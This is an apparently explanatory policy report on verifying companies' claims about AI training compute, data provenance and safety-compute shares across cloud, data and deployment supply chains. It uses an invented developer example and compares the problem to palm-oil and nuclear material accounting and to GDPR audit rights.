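# Verifying where AI training compute and data go across cloud providers, data vendors and deployers

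## Which claims about compute and data need checking, and who holds the evidence?

AI developers, and the companies that rent them computers or sell them data, make claims about how much computing power (compute) went into a model and which data it was trained on. Some of these claims matter legally because several governments attach duties to models above a certain amount of compute. Others appear in customer contracts or in companies' public statements about the limits they set themselves. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that the claimant does not control alone. Much of that evidence is held by chip sellers, cloud providers, data vendors and the organisations that deploy models, and each of these firms has contracts only with its immediate partners.

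Much of the vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group of researchers at companies and universities. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. At the time, companies were publishing non-binding ethics principles, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. The group found no common standard for measuring compute. Chips work with numbers stored in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, so one developer's "operation" can require far less hardware than another's. As a trial, the researchers asked one or more laboratories to account for a single project's compute in great detail. They also described a simple check in which an auditor compares an organisation's computing power with the amount it reported for a project, and asks how it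 used the rest. They saw cloud providers as a promising place for checks because one provider serves many customers. They conceded that broad claims, which usually matter more to the public, are harder to verify than narrow ones.

### Compute, data and the firms that supply them

Training produces a model by repeatedly running a large body of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates training into two stages, pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The same chips can be used for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

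The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary calculation such as a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the number of these operations used in training in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that it is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set one of 10^26, as Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

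Cloud companies commonly bill by time, in chip-hours: one chip for one hour. Converting chip-hours to operations takes an assumption about how hard the chips worked:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. The same number of chip-hours would put a run below the 10^26 threshold at 30% utilisation and above it at 50%, so an invoice alone cannot show whether the run crossed the threshold.

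Several kinds of firm are involved in supplying, training and deploying an AI model. A chip seller supplies the hardware. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, installs it in data centres and rents it out, sometimes to a reseller that rents it to others. A data vendor collects, labels, licenses or generates data. The developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in its own product or work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds intermediaries that label data, adapt models or monitor them and seldom deal with end users. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over a network interface (an API), and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer.

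### Four kinds of claim

A positive claim has the form "we trained this model on this data". It concerns one model and one dataset, so a checker can ask for the code, logs and files of that run and ignore everything else. If the claim also means "and on nothing more", it becomes a negative claim, and the checker has to look beyond that run.

"None of our training runs exceeded 10^26 operations" is a negative claim, and negative claims are the hardest to check. A thorough inspection can establish that the claim holds for the runs the developer discloses, but one undisclosed run above 10^26 operations would still make it false. The checker therefore needs evidence that the developer disclosed every run, and the developer's own list cannot provide it. That evidence has to come from an account of everything the developer's chips did, including chips it rented elsewhere.

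Anthropic came close to such a claim in December 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of its Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models. The statement also omits models that Anthropic never released and runs that it abandoned, so even if true, it falls well short of a claim about all runs.

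A claim to have paused training is also a negative claim, that no run began before a certain date. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, a blogger objected in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training started. The blogger still believed that something had changed, because Anthropic had reported the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Such liability gives outsiders some reason to believe a claim they cannot inspect, but it does not reveal the dates.

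The broader the claim, the more chips a checker has to account for. Checking a claim about one developer means accounting for every chip it owns or rents, while checking that nobody in the world has passed a compute threshold means accounting for nearly all the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the same total performance as about 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. On the assumptions above, 16 million H100s can perform 10^26 operations in less than five hours.

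An allocation claim states what share of a developer's compute went to a purpose such as safety work. To check it, someone has to establish both the safety compute and the total, and then decide whether the work counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measurement of how the company allocates its compute and a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures. That access could settle the totals. The definition is harder to check because the company itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches complained about a related promise. A developer can raise its reported safety share by leaving chips out of the total, which requires a false or incomplete record, or by widening its definition of safety, which it can do even with accurate and complete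 records.

The fourth kind is the restriction claim, such as "we do not train on your data". It is a negative claim about one dataset, so it is false if any training run used the data. In practice it is also a promise about the future, and it covers every firm that receives the data. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how hard such promises are to pin down in European data protection law. That law distinguishes a controller, which decides how to use personal data and bears the main responsibility, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. AI service providers that use customer data to improve their services typically call themselves processors in their contracts, although they are probably controllers for that use. The EU's Court of Justice gives the facts more weight than the contract, but someone still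 has to sue or investigate to establish those facts.

### One invented model and its records

Suppose a developer called Alder builds a model called Larch. Alder rents 12,000 H100s for 60 days from a reseller, which leases them from a cloud provider, which bought them from a chip seller. The rental comes to 17.3 million chip-hours, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Alder licenses customer-service transcripts from a data vendor, which had bought some of them from a call-centre company. A software firm then builds Larch into a tool for insurers, whose staff type their clients' details into it.

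| Firm | Records it holds | What those records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Invoices, serial numbers, delivery addresses | Who uses the chips now, and for what |
| Cloud provider | Lease with the reseller; chip, power and network logs | Who the reseller's customer is; the purpose of the work |
| Reseller | Contract and invoices for Alder's 17.3 million chip-hours | What Alder ran; what it rented elsewhere |
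| Data vendor | Licence to Alder, purchase contracts, copies of the files | Whether Alder trained on the files, and in which model |
| Alder (developer) | Code, training logs, dataset lists, saved versions of Larch | How the call-centre company obtained the transcripts |
| Software firm (deployer) | User logs, its own instructions to the model, contract with Alder | Which data Alder used; whether Alder trains on insurers' text |

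Alder's logs and the vendor's copies of the transcripts provide much of the evidence needed to show that Larch learned from them. The claim that Alder never passed 10^26 is harder to verify. The reseller's invoices are consistent with it, but Alder may have rented chips from three other providers, and none of the four has any reason to know about the others. The software firm may promise insurers that nobody will train on their clients' details, but checking that promise requires storage and training logs at Alder, which the software firm cannot open.

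### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly. It may also know their partners, but it often knows nothing about the connections beyond them. The insurer in the example knows the software firm and may have heard of Alder, but it has no reason to know that the reseller exists.

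Chains also change from one use to the next, because the data can determine which service receives it. The full set of participants may be known only after the result is produced. A firm that does not know who it may later have to answer to does not know which records to keep, and auditors' right to inspect logs is of little use if the firm has deleted them.

The same pattern appears with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt but see only that one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that knowledge of risks stays inside individual firms probably because of commercial confidentiality. If that is right, better record-keeping alone will not let organisations see further along the chain, since firms that hold the information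 have reasons to withhold it.

A checker also cannot determine the history just by examining the end product. Developers increasingly train models on the outputs of other models. Different sources can produce the same output, and Hopkins and colleagues observe that these outputs carry no reliable mark of the model or examples behind them.

Cobbe and colleagues consider several ways to see further along the supply chain and expect modest gains. Know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its customers are, cover one or two steps of the chain. Tracking data as it moves could cover more. European law also gives people a right to learn who has received their personal data, but a company that does not know the recipients' names may give only categories of recipient, which are much less useful.

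### Audit rights beyond the first contract

An audit right is a legal or contractual right to inspect another party's records, systems or premises. It normally applies only between parties to a contract. For example, the reseller may inspect Alder, and the cloud provider may inspect the reseller. Extending the right past the accountability horizon lets a checker inspect a firm with which it has no contract. One way to do this is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The right then extends down the chain until a firm fails to pass it on. The other way is a direct grant, in which a law or a set of contracts gives one checker access to every firm concerned. Some laws already do this within limits.

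An auditor who holds both the reseller's billing records and Alder's training logs can compare them. If the reseller billed Alder for 17.3 million chip-hours and Alder's logs account for 15 million, the auditor can ask about the missing 2.3 million. The reseller does not have Alder's logs, and Alder has no reason to volunteer the difference. The comparison still relies on honest labels, and a firm can sometimes relabel a computation or dataset, giving it a new stated user, purpose or origin without changing the computation or data.

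Experience in older industries is a reason for caution about supplier audits. Brown cites a 2021 Brazilian police investigation that found companies had illegally extracted gold from the Kayapó indigenous land since 2015. Some of it may have ended up in phones and game consoles, despite supplier codes of conduct and audit processes. Google required certified ore from its suppliers but ruled out a single independent audit protocol for the supply chain. Gold is harder to trace than a data centre in one respect, because refiners can melt gold from different sources together, but text files and model outputs are just as easy to mix.

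### A public map with private gaps

Auditing a supply chain requires knowing who is in it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out from public sources. They ran automated Google searches on 36 large model providers, month by month from November 2022, for words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition". A language model then read each page twice and extracted every relationship between two organisations, with its type, direction and status. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that appeared fewer than three times. They checked 50 relationships by hand. Forty-five were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and the source was no longer available or could not be checked for the other four.

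The map confirms that access can pass through a middleman even between very large companies. According to one entry, drawn from a news report, ByteDance accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. The map also shows loops in the chain, so an auditor cannot start at the top and work down. For example, Meta bought 49% of the data vendor Scale AI, Scale AI prepared training data for Google, and Google's cloud division signed a $10 billion contract with Meta.

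Loops also affect how far to trust the evidence. A cloud provider's logs are a less independent check on a developer if the provider owns part of it. Cen and colleagues found reports linking Microsoft and OpenAI as investor and recipient in each of 48 months, and as supplier and customer in 39 of them.

The map's compute and hardware relationships are as concentrated as if they were split equally among about 18 firms, compared with about 38 for data. This suggests that an auditor of compute would have fewer firms to approach, though the measure counts reported relationships, not the volume that passes through them.

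The dataset's large gap is private deals, because confidential contracts leave no public document to search. Coverage is also thinner for companies further removed from the 36 starting companies. About 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, each appear in only one document, and those documents include press releases that may overstate a deal. Alder's lease from the reseller, or the vendor's purchase of call-centre transcripts, could easily be missing. Where a relationship does appear, the dataset has no field for the chip-hours delivered or for either party's right to inspect the other.

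## Why are compute and data easy to relabel?

Alder's invoices and training logs could agree on every chip-hour and still mislead an auditor, because much of their content is labels that people chose, such as the customer on an invoice or the project in a log entry. The supplier's name on a dataset licence is also a label of this kind.

### User, purpose and origin

Suppose Alder sets up an affiliate called Birch, which leases another 12,000 chips from a different reseller. Birch's chips run Alder's code and train Alder's model. The second reseller's records correctly name Birch as the customer, so an auditor who adds up the invoices made out to Alder finds only half the compute.

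Firms with nothing to hide can also disagree about who is using a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services and share the revenue with the developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count the chips running these models as the developer's. It also notes uncertainty about how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business.

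The recorded purpose of a computation is usually a label that an engineer typed when starting the job, and changing it from "pretraining" to "evaluation" takes a few seconds. Measurements of power and network traffic may expose this mislabeling, but some purposes leave no physical trace. For example, an experiment on how a model stores facts might help researchers detect deception or build a cheaper model. The chips run the same computation in both cases, and the researchers may intend both uses.

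Of the three labels, origin is the least tied to the data itself. Alder would get identical text whether it scraped ten years of posts from a public forum or licensed them from the forum's owner. A licence signed later would make the scraped copy look like the licensed one. The vendor's call-centre transcripts would also be identical if they had come from a thief instead of the call-centre company.

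### How physical goods keep their labels

Palm oil buyers have a similar problem, because they cannot tell by looking whether a tank of oil came from a certified plantation or from cleared rainforest. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which runs the main certification scheme, allows several ways of tracking certified oil. In a segregated supply chain, certified oil travels in its own tanks from the plantation to the factory, so all the oil the buyer receives is certified. This method depends on physical separation at each step, so auditors have to inspect tanks and pipes as well as paperwork.

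Mass balance doesn't require separate tanks. A refinery that buys 300 tonnes of certified oil and 700 tonnes of ordinary oil can mix them and then sell 300 tonnes, less processing losses, as certified. A customer who pays for certified oil may receive none of it. The auditor checks that certified sales never exceed certified purchases, which requires reliable weights at the gate and honest site records.

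Under book and claim, a grower sells certificates for its certified oil separately from the oil itself, and a soap maker on another continent buys enough certificates to cover the ordinary oil it uses. Markets for renewable electricity certificates work similarly. The system depends on a registry that issues one certificate per unit and cancels it once it is used, since otherwise two buyers could claim the same unit.

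Different claims about AI need different versions of this. Mass balance is enough for an allocation claim, which depends on the total compute used for safety work and not on which chips did it. A promise not to train on a customer's data needs segregation, since training on a single file would break it. A claim about the largest training run falls in between. If Alder used 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, it might have done one run above the 10^26 threshold or ten runs well below it, so the auditor needs separate accounts for each run. Book and claim would suit training data poorly, because a developer could buy licences for a billion documents and train on a different billion.

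### Nuclear material accountancy

Anthropic has conceded that AI training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. Plutonium is a closer comparison because a dangerous amount fits in a suitcase, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has spent decades checking that states do not divert it.

The agency's method starts with bookkeeping. A plant operator divides the site into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals the operator stops, measures what is there and compares it with the books:

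material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should hold 105 kg. A count of 104.2 kg leaves 0.8 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements themselves, and they fit seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unseen between visits.

Measurement error limits what inspectors can learn from a plant's material accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, meaning that it cannot rule out a bomb made from that amount. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year. If it measures that flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, so inspectors at such plants rely heavily on seals and cameras.

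The books also cover only the material a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and reported no diversion, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. Chips a developer leaves off its list would pose the same problem.

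### Chip-hours are scarce and copies are free

A chip-hour, like a gram of plutonium, can be used only once. If Alder logs 15 million of its 17.3 million chip-hours as training for Larch and another 4 million as safety research, at least one entry is wrong. A provider can divide a chip among several customers, but their portions still add up to one chip. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and this arithmetic supports the claim as far as quantity is concerned. Compute accounting uses the same arithmetic to extend Brundage and colleagues' check from a single project to everything the chips could have done.

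Unlike plutonium, a chip-hour leaves no material for an inspector to measure later. An inspector who arrives in June can count the chips, but has to rely on logs, or on measurements someone took in May, to learn whether anyone used them that month.

A company could hide some of its compute use by reporting chips as idle. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute. Their example lists 7% as idle, which covers spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. If Alder reported 7% of its 17.3 million chip-hours as idle and secretly used them, it would gain about 1.2 million chip-hours, or 1.7 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. That is only about 2% of the 10^26 threshold, but the same fraction of a much larger fleet would be a significant amount.

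No such balance holds for data. Copying data takes nothing from the original, so no stock count anywhere in the chain can reveal an extra copy. When the vendor sells transcripts to Alder, the vendor and the call-centre company still have them, and an auditor who counts the vendor's files before and after the sale gets the same number. Alder can show an auditor an empty folder as evidence that it has deleted the transcripts, but the folder would also be empty if Alder had kept a backup in another building.

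Training does not use data up, so a developer can train on the same data many times. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the example of a model whose developer trained it 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 10 trillion tokens in all. A single pass through 10 trillion different tokens would have taken the same compute. Even an exact account of the compute would therefore leave the dataset's size uncertain by a factor of 164.

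Copying also opens a gap in the compute balance, because a finished model is a file, and so is a dataset that another model wrote. Suppose Birch trains a model on chips that no auditor knows about and sends Alder the weights. Alder's account still balances, because its chips did exactly what its logs record. The file may represent 10^25 operations of work, but receiving it uses almost none of Alder's chip-hours. An auditor of compute therefore also has to ask about incoming files, which stock counts cannot track.

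### Running a model in order to train it

Even an honest developer can find some labels hard to assign. Training and inference are mostly separate in pretraining, but reinforcement learning mixes them. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and each attempt is ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

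A rough calculation gives the size of the overlap. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines approximate training compute as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Of the six operations, about two go to running the model forwards, which is also roughly the cost of inference, and four to working out how to change the weights. Say a model writes ten attempts at each problem, all of similar length, and the developer trains on the best one. For every token it trains on, the chips spend about 20 operations per parameter on writing and 6 on learning, so inference makes up 77% of the total. If the developer trains on all ten attempts, inference falls to 25%.

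If a reinforcement learning stage used 2 × 10^25 operations and kept one attempt in ten, filing the attempts under "inference" would leave only 4.6 × 10^24 under "training". This would move the stage's training total from above the European threshold of 10^25 to below it. Dean and Larsen put these attempts in a category called internal inference, alongside evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. They then sort that category by whether the work advances capabilities, because an auditor would learn very little from the heading alone.

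Internal agents run on inference and make it a large category of compute use. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that in August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at a time doing research and engineering on its main internal platform. An agent's chip-hours may belong to capability research, safety research or routine maintenance, depending on what a person or another agent asked it to do.

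The purpose of a computation can change after it has finished. For example, Alder might test Larch on 50,000 programming problems in March to find out whether the model writes insecure code. The log would accurately record an evaluation. If a different team trained Larch's successor on the successful answers in June, the March computation would have generated training data, but its log entry would not have changed. Dean and Larsen want each log entry for inference to state whether the output feeds into training. That statement would be accurate only as of its last update, so an auditor would have to follow the output file for as long as anyone kept it.

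### What the European Commission counts

Any law that sets a compute threshold has to settle these questions. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Above it, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure of 10^23 operations, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text.

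The two thresholds use different definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. For the systemic-risk threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning attempts therefore count, even though the chips are running the model rather than changing its weights. The guidelines also list exceptions, which may change as the technology does.

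| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation (learning from another model's outputs) | No |
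| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Evaluations and attack tests that are purely diagnostic | No |
| Experiments that help only through what human researchers learn | No |

Together, these distinctions leave room for relabelling, though most are sensible individually. The guidelines exclude public synthetic data, for instance, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Suppose Alder uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate a private dataset and 8 × 10^24 to train a model on it. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold. If Alder then posts the dataset on a public website, the first 4 × 10^24 no longer counts under a literal reading of the exception. The model falls to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the computation is the same.

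The exclusion for evaluations covers only compute used "purely" for evaluation. Alder's March test of Larch qualified when it ran. By June the answers had become training data for the successor, and if they stayed private, the compute used to generate them belonged in the successor's total. The exclusion for exploratory research depends on who learns from the results. If human researchers read the results of a failed experiment and think of a better method, the compute isn't counted. It is less clear whether it counts when an AI agent reads them.

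The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever number format the chip uses. This gives developers the common unit that Brundage and colleagues could not find in 2020. But an auditor who converts the chip-hours on an invoice into operations still needs to know which format the run used, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

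The guidelines also tolerate an error of 30% either way in a developer's estimate. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. This margin is much wider than the 1% in the plutonium example, but it serves a different purpose. The threshold is meant to identify models that deserve closer attention, and a model just below it is hardly safer than one just above.

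### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. Many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, but it was much smaller because it didn't include compute secured later.

The words "to date" fix the total at its July 2023 level, while OpenAI's compute was growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then, which entitled the team to 20 units over four years. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the period. It could then keep its promise by devoting 1.3% of its compute to the problem. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could mean chips already running or contracts for chips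 not yet built.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They said it was never clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, or whether the team would get it in equal yearly portions or mostly at the end. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. These accounts agree and make it likely that the team got much less than it expected. They cannot establish that OpenAI broke its commitment, because a schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year would have allowed a small share in the first.

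### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are more precise, and they describe compute the company had already used. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Of the compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety work. Infobae's examples of safety work are alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how models work inside) and evaluation tests.

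The total here is research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research. In a press release, the company could truthfully report the other research as either 4% of its total compute or 6% of its research compute.

Anthropic's two percentages also limit how much of its research compute agents could have directed. If the agent-directed compute is part of the research total, it can make up no more than about half of it, because 12% of anything larger would exceed 6% of the whole. If it made up exactly half, the human-directed compute would have contained no safety work. If it made up a quarter, which seems more plausible, 4% of the human-directed compute would have gone to safety work. An auditor could ask for the actual share to see how well the 12% figure represents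 the company's research.

One week is a small sample because compute use is uneven. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model, as Infobae notes, so its share depends heavily on whether a large training run is under way. For example, safety work might use 6 of 100 units of compute while a pretraining run uses 50. In the week after the run ends, safety's share would rise from 6% to 12% without any new safety work, provided the freed chips go to customers and no longer count toward the total.

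The Indian Express reports that Anthropic describes the figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research relies more on people than on chips. Both caveats suggest that 6% understates the company's safety effort. But if work that leans towards safety counts as safety, as the rule for shared work implies, a project that somebody judges to be 50% safety adds nothing to the share, while one judged to be 55% safety adds all of its compute.

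Suppose Alder has 100 units of compute in one month. It uses 40 to serve customers, 44 for capability research, 3 for alignment and interpretability, 5 for evaluations that serve both safety and capability, and 4 for monitors that look for misuse, and it leaves 4 idle. Alder could calculate all of the following figures from the same logs.

| What Alder counts as safety | Out of | Calculation | Safety share |
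|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | All compute | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| Alignment and interpretability | Research compute | 3 / 52 | 6% |
| The same, plus half of the evaluations | Research compute | 5.5 / 52 | 11% |
| The same, plus all of the evaluations | Research compute | 8 / 52 | 15% |
| The same, plus evaluations and misuse monitors | Research compute and monitors | 12 / 56 | 21% |

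Moving the evaluations alone takes Alder from 6% to 15%.

A rising safety share is also ambiguous, because the extra compute can come from different places. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute to safety research delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. If Alder took 5 units from its customers and gave them to alignment research, its safety share by the strict definition would rise from 6% to 14%, while capability research would stay at 44 units. Somebody who wants to know whether Alder is slowing down should ask how much compute goes to capability research.

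### Can a stricter definition fix the purpose label?

Dean and Larsen classify more work as capabilities than Anthropic does: they include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This avoids arguments over whether a project is 50% or 55% safety. It still requires some judgement, because they also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" side effects on capabilities, which allows for some effect. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot use compute from the exempt category to make large gains in capability.

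Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, assume that companies will reframe their work to escape a limit. They point out that a simple definition that counts everything an AI company does as capabilities would prevent this. They prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. They would still rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt useful capabilities work, and they do not try to classify activities that take little compute.

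That preference suits a cap on capability research, where overcounting errs on the side of caution, but it suits a safety pledge much less well. A company with a large safety programme might have to report a small one, because so much of its work has some use for capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that if their definition proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work, which is the category that safety pledges are about.

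Anthropic expects its figures to shift if laboratories agree to slow down together. Some of that shift would reflect real changes, and some could come from staff describing the same projects differently once the description had consequences. Dean and Larsen accept that projects can be misclassified without intent to deceive. They suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. Outside readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

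Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, auditors could confirm the cut in their illustration, in which capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They could not confirm that 4% went to other kinds of research, because the margin of error is larger than that share.

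## Which audit rights already reach past the first contract?

Dean and Larsen's audits would take place inside an AI company, with its cooperation. Checking Alder's labels against the records of its reseller and cloud provider is harder, because neither firm has any duty to an outside checker unless a contract or law creates one. An audit right can reach such firms through a direct contract, a flow-down clause, a statute that binds every firm in the chain, or a regulator with its own inspection powers.

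In a direct contract, the supplier can negotiate limits on the customer's audit right. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Audits and processing* allows the customer one audit request in any twelve months, so a customer that used its request in January could do little if it became suspicious in March.

With a flow-down clause, the checker may never learn which firm failed to pass the right on, because it has not seen the later contracts. Suppose an insurer's right has to pass from the software firm to Alder, from Alder to the reseller and from the reseller to the cloud provider. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the right reaches the cloud provider 73% of the time. The last step probably fails more often than one time in ten, because a small reseller cannot dictate terms to a large cloud provider.

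A statute that binds firms directly applies without an audit clause in each contract, but only to firms that fit its definitions and fall within its territory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that developers could evade some hardware checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. Renting elsewhere can also take their computing out of a statute's reach. A regulator with its own inspection power does not need a contract either, but it has limited staff and may inspect only for the purposes in its founding law.

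### Personal data and the chain of processors

The EU's data protection law relies mainly on flow-down clauses. When an insurer's staff type clients' details into the software firm's tool, the insurer is the controller and the software firm is its processor. Alder, which runs Larch to produce the answers, is a sub-processor, a processor that another processor hires. The reseller and the cloud provider are also sub-processors if the details pass through their machines.

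Under Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the software firm may not bring in Alder without the insurer's written permission. If the insurer gives general permission in advance, the software firm must announce each new sub-processor and give the insurer time to object. The contract must require the software firm to supply all the information needed to show that it complies, and to allow inspections by the insurer or an auditor the insurer appoints. The software firm must impose the same duties on Alder, and Alder must impose them on the reseller.

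But Alder's contract is with the software firm, so the insurer may depend on that firm to enforce the clause. If Alder fails in its duties, the software firm is fully liable to the insurer. The insurer may recover money by claiming damages, but it would not get Alder's logs that way.

In 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked how far down the chain a controller has to look. The EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, however low the risk. One reason is that if a firm in the middle goes bankrupt or stops answering, the controller has to contact the next one. The insurer had no reason to know about the reseller when Alder only trained Larch there, but it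 should have the reseller's name on file once clients' details run through the reseller's machines.

The duty to check those firms is looser. The controller must verify that every firm in the chain offers sufficient guarantees, but it can start from what its own processor tells it and look further if the information seems incomplete or the risk is high. The EDPB expects it to check a sample of sub-processing contracts, not collect them all, and to ask for a particular contract after, say, a data breach. The European Commission's standard clauses let the processor black out business secrets in the copy it provides. For low-risk data, an insurer could therefore meet its duties down to the cloud provider without anyone visiting a site. The EDPB also warns that contract clauses cannot by themselves prove that firms do what they promised.

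The right is limited more tightly for claims about AI, because it covers only personal data that a firm handles on the controller's behalf. It does cover Alder's promise not to train on clients' details, since a processor may use such data only on documented instructions. If Alder trained on the details for its own purposes, Article 28 would treat it as a controller for that use, but the insurer could still demand evidence of whether Alder had followed instructions. That evidence includes training logs for models unrelated to the insurer, which Alder would have commercial reasons to withhold. The right does not cover the size of Larch's training run or Alder's purchase of transcripts from the data vendor.

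Data protection authorities have wider powers. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand information from any controller or processor and enter its premises, so they could investigate the vendor and the call-centre company as well as Alder. But they could use these powers only for questions about personal data, so they could not use them to check whether a training run passed 10^26 operations.

### Financial firms and their technology suppliers

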